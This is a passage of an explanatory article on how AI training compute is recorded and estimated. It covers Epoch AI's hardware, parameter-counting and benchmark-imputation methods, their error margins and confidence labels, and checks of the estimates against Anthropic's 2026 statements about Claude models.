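# Data quality of compute and training-run records in AI research

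## What a training-run record contains and who relies on it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since the late 2010s, researchers have collected figures for it, along with the type and number of chips used and the training time. Forecasters judge the pace of AI progress partly from these figures, and some laws apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute. Developers publish a minority of the figures and outsiders estimate many of the others, but most models have no public figure.

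An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as an iterative process in which the model is exposed to a large amount of data and its parameters adapt to that data. In each step of training a language model, roughly, the chips take in a batch of text, the model predicts each next word or piece of a word, and the software shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Meta scheduled 1.2 million such steps for the first phase of training Llama 3 405B, a language model it released in 2024. At intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, so that training can resume after a fault. A training run is one such process, whether it runs continuously or stops and resumes.

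Large language models are usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Reinforcement learning then rewards good outputs. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes this second stage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the one that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. In practice the stages divide further. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists three phases of pretraining (the bulk of the text, then longer passages, then a short finish on high-quality data), followed by six rounds of later training.

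Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, distinguishes the final training run, which produces the version a developer releases, from the experimental or "derisking" runs that prepare for it. Public figures for a model's training compute normally exclude the preparatory runs.

### Chips, hours and operations

A complete description of a training run includes the type and number of chips, the hours they ran, how close they came to full speed, the total operations performed, the number of breakdowns and restarts, and the cost. Several of these facts determine one another, so outsiders can sometimes work out a missing one.

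Training consists mostly of arithmetic on decimal numbers. One such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second, written FLOP/s, which is easily confused with FLOP, the amount of work. Heim and Koessler give the example of the NVIDIA A100, a graphics processor (GPU) that many developers have used for training. Its peak speed in a common number format is 312 trillion FLOP/s, so one A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

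Real training never keeps up that pace, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak that training achieves, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs spread over many chips. The main quantities then fit into one formula:

compute (FLOP) = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak speed (FLOP/s) × utilisation

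The 3,600 only converts hours into seconds. The first two terms multiplied together give chip-hours, the usual unit for buying or reserving computing time.

A hypothetical run on 100 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, lasts ten days at 40% utilisation. It uses 24,000 chip-hours and, by the formula, about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A run on 200 of the same chips for five days at the same utilisation uses the same chip-hours and compute. Neither figure is enough to work out how long a run took, so wall-clock time needs to be recorded separately.

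Breakdowns make it unclear which hours to count. The chips in a large run work in lockstep, and a single failure can force the entire job to restart. Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of pretraining Llama 3 405B, roughly one every three hours. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or changes of settings, and 419 were unplanned. Automation handled nearly all of them, and Meta still reached more than 90% effective training time, its term for the share of elapsed time spent on useful training. If stoppages took up one of the ten days in the invented run, and the developer measured the 40% only while the job was running, the true total would be 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and the formula as applied above would overstate it by 11%.

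Some operations performed during training also contribute nothing to the final model. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained a 175-billion-parameter language model on 992 A100s. Several times the model's prediction error rose sharply instead of falling. The team then went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with smaller adjustments to the model, losing all the work the chips had done since that checkpoint. Epoch AI's database has separate utilisation columns for the operations that went into the model and for all the operations the hardware performed.

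People also disagree about which stages of training belong in the total. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning (further training of an already pretrained model) usually added only about 1%. The European Union's AI Act, in its explanatory recitals, also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The choice made little difference when the Act was drafted, since pretraining then accounted for 90 to 99% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning and other methods that can use a great deal of compute, so two accurate records of the same model can now give quite different totals.

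### Logs, papers and database entries

The developer's own logs are the fullest record. *From Detection to Recovery*, a 2026 paper by the infrastructure company Lablup, analyses the logs of a Korean project that trained a 102-billion-parameter model on a cluster of 504 GPUs between August and December 2025. The logs cover 224 training sessions over 73 days and include 751 different measurements of the machines, 523 checkpoint events and the outcome of every automatic restart attempt. Researchers can use logs like these to reconstruct when the chips were training and when they were idle. But the operators had not recorded the speed of each training step, and they noticed slow machines only by comparing one session with another. Lablup says that little operational evidence of this kind is public.

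Outsiders normally see a technical paper or a model card, the short fact sheet that developers publish with a model. These replace the log with a few totals that the developer chooses. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), for example, gives "effective" pretraining times of 36 and 49 days for the two smaller Salamandra language models, and adds that hardware failures made the real times slightly longer. A table of run lengths that lists "49 days" would therefore slightly understate the elapsed time.

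Developers occasionally release complete logbooks, as Meta did for OPT. The OPT paper is also unusually open about the run. It reports at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 machines taken out of service in two months, and speeds of up to 147 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 47% of the A100's peak.

An entry in an outside database is a less direct record of a training run, because someone has to convert what the developer published into standard fields. Epoch AI illustrates its own entries with Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model that Epoch describes as one of the best-documented recent models.

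| Field | Entry for Llama 2 70B | What the field means |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | NVIDIA A100, 80 GB | Type of chip |
| Hardware quantity | 1,000 | Number of chips |
| Training time | 1,728 hours | Time by the clock, all training stages included |
| Training compute | 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP | Pretraining plus fine-tuning |
| Utilisation | 0.419 | Share of peak speed that went into the model |
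| Compute cost | $1,102,561 | Share of the hardware's price used up, plus energy, in 2023 dollars |
| Confidence | Confident | Accurate within a factor of three |

The seven entries are consistent with one another, but they are not all independent. A thousand chips running for 1,728 hours make 1,728,000 chip-hours, within half a percent of the 1,720,320 that Epoch AI cites in its notes on the model, and the cost works out at about 64 cents per chip-hour. Epoch AI estimated the compute once from the hardware and once from the size of the model and its training text, and got 7.7 × 10^23 and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The compute entry, 8.1 × 10^23, lies between the two. The utilisation entry, 0.419, equals that compute figure divided by the peak output of A100s over the cited chip-hours, so using it to check the compute would be circular.

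Epoch AI's database has a column for a model's publication date but none for the start and end dates of its training or for restarts. For fine-tuned models, the training time leaves out the earlier model they were built on, but the training compute can include it. When it does, dividing compute by time gives a meaningless speed. Speed can't be calculated this way for most models, because only 15% of the 3,731 in the database in late November 2026 had a figure for training time, and 38% had one for training compute.

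### Where the public databases come from

The forerunner is OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*. It covered 15 systems and found that the compute used by the largest of them had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. OpenAI aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three, and in most cases it confirmed its numbers with the people who had built the systems, some of whom could not make the details public. The analysis included only systems that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information for an estimate, so this first dataset already left out systems whose developers had disclosed too little.

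Four years later, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled 123 systems going back to 1952. They found that compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Doubling every six months means fourfold growth in a year, while doubling every 3.4 months means more than elevenfold growth. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the difference to the small samples of earlier studies and their assumption of a single trend. They also identified a separate group of very large models from late 2015 onward, whose compute doubled only about every ten months. They admitted that they had sorted models into that group by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical rule. Much of the disagreement over growth rates was therefore about which models to include.

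That dataset became Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI, founded in 2021, maintains what it describes as the most comprehensive public databases on training compute, and the Stanford AI Index and the UK government cite its work. An automated weekly search finds new models, and staff add others by hand. Anyone can download and reuse the data if they credit Epoch AI, which helps explain why it is so widely used.

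### What people use the figures for

Growth forecasts compare future training runs with past ones. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that the data center campuses likely to be possible by 2030 would support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Hardware studies make similar comparisons for the present. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compared the growth of the leading machines with that of the largest training runs, which it put at four- to fivefold a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress measure how much capability developers get from each operation, so they need the compute of every model they compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put the gain at about sixfold a year.

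Some laws also use training compute as a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its provider. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as does California's SB 53. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) used growth trends to forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

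Some of these uses need more accurate records than others. An error of a factor of three barely shows on a graph that runs from the 1950s to the present and spans some twenty powers of ten, but near a threshold it can change whether a model is counted as above or below the line. A model with a recorded 5 × 10^25 FLOP and Epoch AI's highest confidence label could have used anything from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, so it could lie on either side of a 10^26 threshold. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, stated that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's Claude models, and that most of those released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report on a Chinese technology news site.

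How often are the figures in these records right, how far off are the wrong ones, and which models are missing? What can we learn from the records about why developers use compute as they do? A developer with a fixed number of chip-hours can use many chips briefly or fewer chips for months, and can start now or wait for better chips. To find out what drives those choices, we need each run's length and number of chips as well as its total compute, for enough models to show a pattern.

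## How training compute is estimated when it is not reported

When a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI enters that figure in its database. Otherwise, its staff estimate the compute from other public information. If they know which chips ran and for how long, they can calculate how many operations the chips performed. If they know the model's size and the amount of training data, they can count the operations that training required. If they have neither set of facts, they can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is public. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from model size and training data when it can, and considers estimates from test scores more speculative than those from the other two methods.

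Developers could in principle measure the operations in a training run with a profiler, a tool that logs what a chip does while a program runs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, an early guide to the hardware and counting methods, tested several profilers and found none that handled a full training step reliably. So even people with access to the training code often estimate the compute instead.

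### Multiplying chips by hours

The hardware method applies the formula from the previous section: chips × hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation. Epoch AI's worked example is Image GPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI wrote that training the large version took "roughly 2500 V100-days". A V100-day is one V100, an older NVIDIA GPU, running for a day. The figure is total chip-time, so it doesn't give the length of the run.

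OpenAI did not report two inputs to the estimate, the number format and the utilisation. A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits it uses for each number. Epoch AI assumed 16 bits, because a large company in 2020 would probably have optimised its training, and looked up the matching peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. It then assumed a utilisation of 0.3, meaning that the chips ran at 30% of peak speed on average.

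2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The answer moves in proportion to the assumed utilisation. At 0.5, the same chip-time gives 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP, two-thirds more.

Few developers report utilisation, and Epoch AI has a value for only 63 of its 3,731 models. *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a University of Calgary coursework report, tabulated 61 such values from a March 2026 download and found a median of 0.36 and a range of 0.17 to 0.56. Over that range, the estimate for Image GPT would vary from 4.6 × 10^21 to 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Teams that publish their utilisation probably worked to improve it, so the true range may extend lower. The guide cites one subjective estimate of 10% for projects that make little effort to optimise. Utilisation may also be rising. Epoch AI found an increase of about 1.1-fold a year among 22 frontier models with a utilisation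 figure, so a fixed default would slowly go out of date.

In *How Green Can AI Be?*, Morand, Ligozat and Névéol (2024) estimated how close chips come to their peak speed during training. They took models from Epoch AI's database that had both a compute figure and a record of chips and hours. They divided each model's compute by its chip's peak speed to get the chip-hours training would have needed at full speed, then compared this with the recorded chip-hours. Across 87 models, the chips averaged about 27% of peak.

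The comparison supports a default utilisation of 0.3 less strongly than it seems to. Some of the compute figures were themselves estimated with the hardware method, so for those models the comparison only recovers the utilisation that someone had assumed. Morand and colleagues also used the speed of each chip's fastest number format throughout, so any model trained in a slower format appears less efficient than it was. They started with 106 models and excluded anomalies, some of which arose because Epoch AI's estimate had used the wrong speed for the chip.

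A wrong guess about the number format can distort a compute estimate more than a wrong utilisation. When a paper gives no format, Epoch AI assumes that the developer used tensor cores, circuits specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, if the chip has them and benefits from them. Otherwise, it assumes ordinary 16-bit arithmetic for models published after 22 June 2017, if the chip gains from it, and 32-bit arithmetic for the rest. The early guide's researchers, however, rarely expected a model to meet the special conditions for full tensor-core speed. When they asked a couple of PhD students how they optimised their training, the typical answer was "I press the train button and wait". Epoch AI's rule therefore probably overstates the compute of some small academic projects.

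When a paper doesn't name the chip, the guide gives the average speed of chips in papers from the same year. These averages are based on only 35 publications, so they vary widely from year to year. The 16-bit average is 18.7 trillion FLOP/s for 2017 and 110 trillion for 2018. Compute estimates for two identical projects, one published in December 2017 and the other in January 2018, could therefore differ almost sixfold.

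Reported GPU-hours can cover more than the model being estimated. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) gives 3.3 million GPU-hours for the whole family of models and 1,720,320 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Using the more prominent family total for the 70B model would nearly double its estimated compute.

### Counting the operations

The counting method estimates training compute from the arithmetic a model performs, without using hardware data. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the model multiplies numbers by its parameters and adds up the results. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or about two floating-point operations (FLOP).

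Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error in the prediction. Starting from the last layer of the model, the software calculates how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed. It also calculates how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, because it needs that result to continue into the layer before. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes four FLOP per parameter. Forward and backward together take six:

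training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The formula counts a token each time the model trains on it. It leaves out the compute used to update the parameters, which is small because training updates them only once per batch of tokens.

The formula also assumes that the model uses every parameter once per token. Its estimates are too low for image-recognition networks, which apply the same parameters at many positions in a picture. For language models they are too high, because embeddings, tables in which the model looks up a list of numbers for each token, contain parameters but require no arithmetic. For the original transformer, the 2017 design on which most language models build, Epoch AI counted operations layer by layer and reached 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The short formula, applied to the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, 37% more. The embeddings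 account for most of the gap. They matter less in models with tens of billions of parameters, where they make up a much smaller share of the total.

Sources also differ in how they count operations. Chips can perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, which some researchers count as one operation. Chip makers count it as two in their peak speeds, and so does Epoch AI, so a reader who confuses the two conventions will get a compute figure that is off by a factor of two.

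The two estimates for Llama 2 70B in the previous section came from these two methods. The model has 70 billion parameters and went once through 2 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

For the hardware method, Epoch AI used the A100's speed in a 16-bit format and assumed a utilisation of 0.40:

1,720,320 hours × 3,600 × 311.84 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The results are 9% apart. This is reassuring because the two calculations share no inputs, so an error in Meta's token count or in the chip Epoch AI looked up would have changed only one result. But the agreement depends partly on the assumed utilization rate of 0.40. The hardware method gives 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP at a rate of 0.3 and 9.7 × 10^23 at 0.5. The check could have exposed an error of a factor of three, but not one of 20%.

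For the guide, Epoch AI compared the methods on a few other models and found that the methods' estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Assuming a utilisation of 0.5 instead of 0.3 changes an estimate by about the same factor.

### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which breaks the assumption that every parameter is used on every token. Part of the model is divided into separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Epoch AI therefore counts only the active experts.

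Counting all of a model's parameters, rather than only those active for each token, can greatly overstate its training compute. Suppose a hypothetical model has 500 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active for any one token, and is trained on 10 trillion tokens. The correct count is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's 10^25 threshold. Using the total number of parameters gives 3 × 10^25, which is twenty times as much and above the threshold. If a developer publishes the total but keeps the active number private, outsiders can only estimate an upper limit.

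Compute for reinforcement learning is difficult to estimate because the model produces much of its own training text. It writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to favour the better attempts. Writing the attempts takes only forward passes, at two FLOP per parameter per token, and learning from them takes the usual six. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of models trained to solve chess puzzles, counts two more for a reference model, which also reads every attempt and keeps the model in training from drifting too far. Its formula for reinforcement learning is 10 × parameters × tokens, or 8 × parameters × tokens without the reference model.

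Those multipliers apply only if the software learns from every token it generates, and it may learn from very few. *Divergent Paths* (2026) breaks down the compute used to train an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, with 8.19 billion parameters. Generating the attempts took 89% of the operations and learning from them took 11%, whereas the multiplier of eight FLOP per parameter implies a split of 25% to 75%. The reported split implies that the model processed about 24 tokens during generation for every token it learned from, partly because the software discarded any group of attempts that had all earned the same reward, since comparing them teaches nothing. An estimate based only on the tokens the model learned from, at six FLOP per parameter, would have captured about a ninth of the compute.

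Scoring a model's answers during reinforcement learning (RL) also takes compute. A simple rule that checks the final answer needs almost none, but some developers use a second large model as the judge. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, compared reward systems on a 3-billion-parameter model under similar total budgets. In the best-scoring runs, learning took about 72% of the compute with rule-based rewards and about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter model did the scoring. Wilhelm and Kao recommend that developers publish this split as well as the total. Outsiders have trouble estimating it because developers rarely report the judge's size and workload.

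Estimates exist where a developer has been open about its training, and the main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 model took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, based on roughly 2 trillion generated tokens. That is about 20% of the compute used to pretrain the underlying model.

Even with good disclosure, the totals are hard to compare. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, a news report on Epoch AI's analysis, notes that "reasoning training" has no precise definition. Some developers combine reinforcement learning with further supervised training on worked examples, and it is often unclear which parts a figure includes. The reasoning phase used about 10^23 FLOP for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 10^20 for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning.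 Both relied heavily on text generated by other AI systems, so some of the computation behind them took place in other models. Epoch AI's March 2026 download had a column for post-training compute, but Malik found an entry for only one of the 3,237 models.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Some developers disclose neither the hardware nor the size of the model. Epoch AI may then impute the training compute, inferring it from the model's scores on benchmarks (standard tests of, for example, science knowledge or programming). Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so a score is weak evidence of compute.

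Researchers can estimate a model's unreported training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark on which the model has a score, they plot the scores of models with known compute against that compute. They fit an S-shaped curve, because scores start near the level of guessing, climb, and then flatten out near full marks. They then find the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and take the median of these estimates. The estimates are less reliable at the flat ends of a curve, since near the top a difference of one or two marks can correspond to a very large difference in compute.

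Epoch AI tested the method by cross-validation. It left out models whose compute it knew, fitted the curves to the rest, and estimated the compute of the models it had left out. In one test it left out all three sizes of Meta's Llama 3 at once.

| Left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
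| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is respectable for a method that uses no information about the training, but the error figure is based on seven estimates, five of which are too high. The method put two models above 10^25 FLOP that had used less, which matters because Epoch AI was using it to decide which models to list as over that threshold.

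Cross-validation also can't check the most important assumption, that the unknown model turns compute into test scores about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. Epoch AI tried to allow for this by using only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 models, but it still thought the models whose compute it wanted to estimate, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were probably more efficient than Llama 3.

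The method overestimates compute for developers that need less of it than their competitors to reach a given score. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a model released a year after the reference models could match their scores with a sixth of their compute, but the method would still assign it the full amount. Epoch AI declined to impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. Anthropic's complaint that outsiders overestimate the compute behind Claude is also consistent with this error.

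Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models either. These models, such as OpenAI's o1, spend extra compute while answering, so a high score may reflect that compute more than a large training run.

Compute figures imputed from a model's scores can mislead researchers who study how compute relates to performance. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is roughly the compute that other models needed to reach GPT-4o's scores. A researcher who plots scores against compute will therefore find GPT-4o close to the trend for other models, whatever compute OpenAI actually used, and may take this as evidence for a relationship that Epoch AI assumed when it made the estimate.

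The problem is worse for studies of algorithmic progress. If OpenAI had reached those scores with a third of the usual compute, the imputed entry would show a training run three times its actual size and hide the improvement.

Epoch AI tells users to leave entries imputed from benchmark scores out of any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and its database has an estimation-method column for filtering them out. The filter may miss entries that rely on benchmark scores indirectly. For example, Epoch AI estimated Claude Opus 4's compute from how much larger it was likely to be than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose own estimate came from benchmark scores.

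### Which methods produce the figures

In late November 2026, the method column was filled in for 1,449 of 3,731 models. The documentation does not break these entries down by method, and one entry can list several methods, as the entry for Llama 2 70B does. The list of models over 10^25 FLOP, which is current to about mid-2025, can be broken down by method because Epoch AI explained how it arrived at each of the 33 entries.

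| Basis for the entry | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Figure published by the developer | 1 | Inflection-2 |
| Counting, from model size and training data | 7 | Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B |
| Chips and training time | 3 | GPT-4, Grok-3 |
| Training cost | 2 | Mistral Large, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Comparison with another model's compute | 3 | Claude Opus 4, Inflection-2.5 |
| Benchmark scores | 7 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
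| Benchmark scores combined with hardware details | 2 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large 2 |
| No figure, only a judgement that the model passed 10^25 | 8 | o1, Sora |

Only one developer had published the training compute itself. Of the 25 models with a compute figure, nine have one based wholly or partly on benchmark scores, including most of the well-known models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These proportions don't apply to the whole database, because the largest models come disproportionately from companies that disclose little.

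Some entries involve several steps of inference. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided the reported training cost by a cloud provider's rental price to get chip-hours. For Inflection-2.5, the developer said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 would make that 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10^25 because it assumed the model had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2. An error in the GPT-4 estimate can therefore affect the records of other companies' models.

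### What the confidence labels mean

Each entry can have one of three main confidence labels. Epoch AI defines each label as a 90% confidence interval, a range it expects to contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Label | Range around the recorded value | For a recorded 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 either way | 3.3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 either way | 10^23 to 10^25 |
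| Speculative | Factor of about 31 either way | 3.2 × 10^22 to 3.1 × 10^25 |

The introduction to Epoch AI's *AI Models* database gives the error factors without mentioning that they are meant to hold only 90% of the time, so a casual reader could take them as hard limits. Even if Epoch AI has judged its uncertainty perfectly, about one in ten entries rated Confident will be wrong by more than a factor of three.

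The label depends on how much the staff had to assume. Figures that are reported directly or calculated entirely from reported details are Confident. Guessing a language model's utilisation doesn't change the label, because the usual range of 0.3 to 0.5 is well within a factor of three. Other missing details can change it. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on a single V100, but its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the tensor cores. Those details could change the result by a factor of four, enough to move an estimate from Confident to Likely.

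Speculative entries rest mostly on plausible ranges for unpublished facts. Developers sometimes say only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points. Epoch AI cites GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative entry because its estimate depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and training duration. Taken literally, the Speculative label puts GPT-4's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a range from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. Few people would take the lower end seriously, since it is below the entry for Llama 2 70B, a much weaker model. Because there are only three confidence labels, a label's range can be much wider than the real uncertainty about a particular model. Epoch AI's list of models over 10^25 FLOP uses different labels and marks GPT-4 as "Low-precision".

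Epoch AI gives each model a single confidence label covering training compute, number of parameters and training dataset size, and sets it by whichever filled-in field is least certain. That field is usually compute, but a model with an exactly reported compute figure and a guessed dataset size would still get a low-confidence label. Users who drop all Speculative entries will therefore lose some reliable compute figures.

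Many older entries had no usable confidence label. In the copy of Epoch AI's notable models that Morand and colleagues downloaded in July 2024, 386 models had a compute figure. Of these, 116 were labeled Confident, 65 Likely, 36 Speculative and 169 Unknown. The labels don't cover training time, number of chips or cost, so the database gives no margin of error for the length of a run.

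## How estimates compare with developers' own figures

Developers seldom publish a compute figure for a model whose compute outsiders have already estimated. More often, an executive mentions what a training run cost, gives a limit the run stayed under, or compares one model with another. Researchers can use these remarks to roughly check the estimates, but there are only a handful about frontier models, most of them from Anthropic.

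### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less, for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish made the same points on social media.

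Kaplan's explanation was algorithmic progress. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

Finding out how far off the estimates were would require comparing each model's estimate with the limit. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP doesn't help much, because Anthropic's statement covers only 2026 and the newest Claude models on the list, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, were released in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and recorded 1.5 × 10^26 with the label "Speculative".

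The clearest miss is a guess by Vladimir Nesov, who posts compute estimates on the discussion forum LessWrong. He had put the pretraining of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a thread started by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, he concluded that some of those models, probably Opus 4.5 to 4.8, had used less than 10^26, and worked out which of his assumptions might have been wrong. His numbers fit the counting formula, 6 × active parameters × tokens. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of training text for each, or 78 trillion tokens:

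6 × 650 × 10^9 × 78 × 10^12 = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens:

6 × 450 × 10^9 × 27 × 10^12 = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and a larger model gets more text. Cutting the parameters by 31% therefore halves the compute, and halving the text per parameter halves it again. Nesov estimated a model size that fit the profit margin on serving the model to customers, assuming that the chips serving it ran at 60 to 70% of capacity. If they run at about 40%, each answer costs more to produce, so a smaller model fits the same margin.

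He also changed the number format he assumed, from 8 bits to 16. NVIDIA's H100 chip performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. So although his FLOP figure fell to a quarter, his hardware estimate only halved, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. A limit stated in FLOP doesn't specify the number format, so the chip time it allows can vary by a factor of two. Nesov chose all these new values to agree with the disclosure, and other combinations would agree with it equally well.

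Checking estimates against an upper limit can reveal only overestimates, even if outsiders err equally often in both directions. If someone had guessed 10^25 FLOP for a model that actually used 9 × 10^25, Anthropic's statement would not have revealed the mistake.

The word "most" also means that some models could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's 2026 releases range from small models such as Haiku 5.5 to the large Mythos and Fable models, and it was already reasonable to assume that the small ones had used less. Nesov reads the statement as consistent with a higher figure for Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5. At least one model that pushed the frontier must have stayed below 10^26 FLOP, but Anthropic doesn't say which one.

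According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the limit includes reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether the total for a model that learned from another model's output should include the compute that went into that other model. Nesov suspects, for example, that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from a larger Mythos model. Epoch AI raised the counting question in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) but did not settle it. The counting method could determine whether some models exceed 10^26 FLOP.

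### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes a newsletter about AI, described it as a 10^26 FLOP model. He was sorting recent models into generations by order of magnitude and had not calculated the figure for this one. Anthropic told him that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and he added the correction to his article.

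Epoch AI then estimated the compute from the cost. "A few tens of millions" is vague, and the compute a dollar buys depends on the chips, the price and the utilisation, so Epoch AI gave a wide range, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. It recorded 3.4 × 10^25, close to the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Mollick's figure was therefore too high by up to a factor of nine. Epoch AI's entry can't be tested against the company's statement, because Epoch AI derived it from that statement.

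Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, allows a better test. Epoch AI imputed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from the model's benchmark scores. Separately, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the model had cost "a few $10M's to train". If the same sum bought roughly the same compute for both models, the true figure is between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and the imputed figure is near the middle of that range. This comparison would have revealed an error of more than about a factor of three in either direction. It is the only case in which a statement from a developer that keeps its compute secret supports an imputed figure.

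### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

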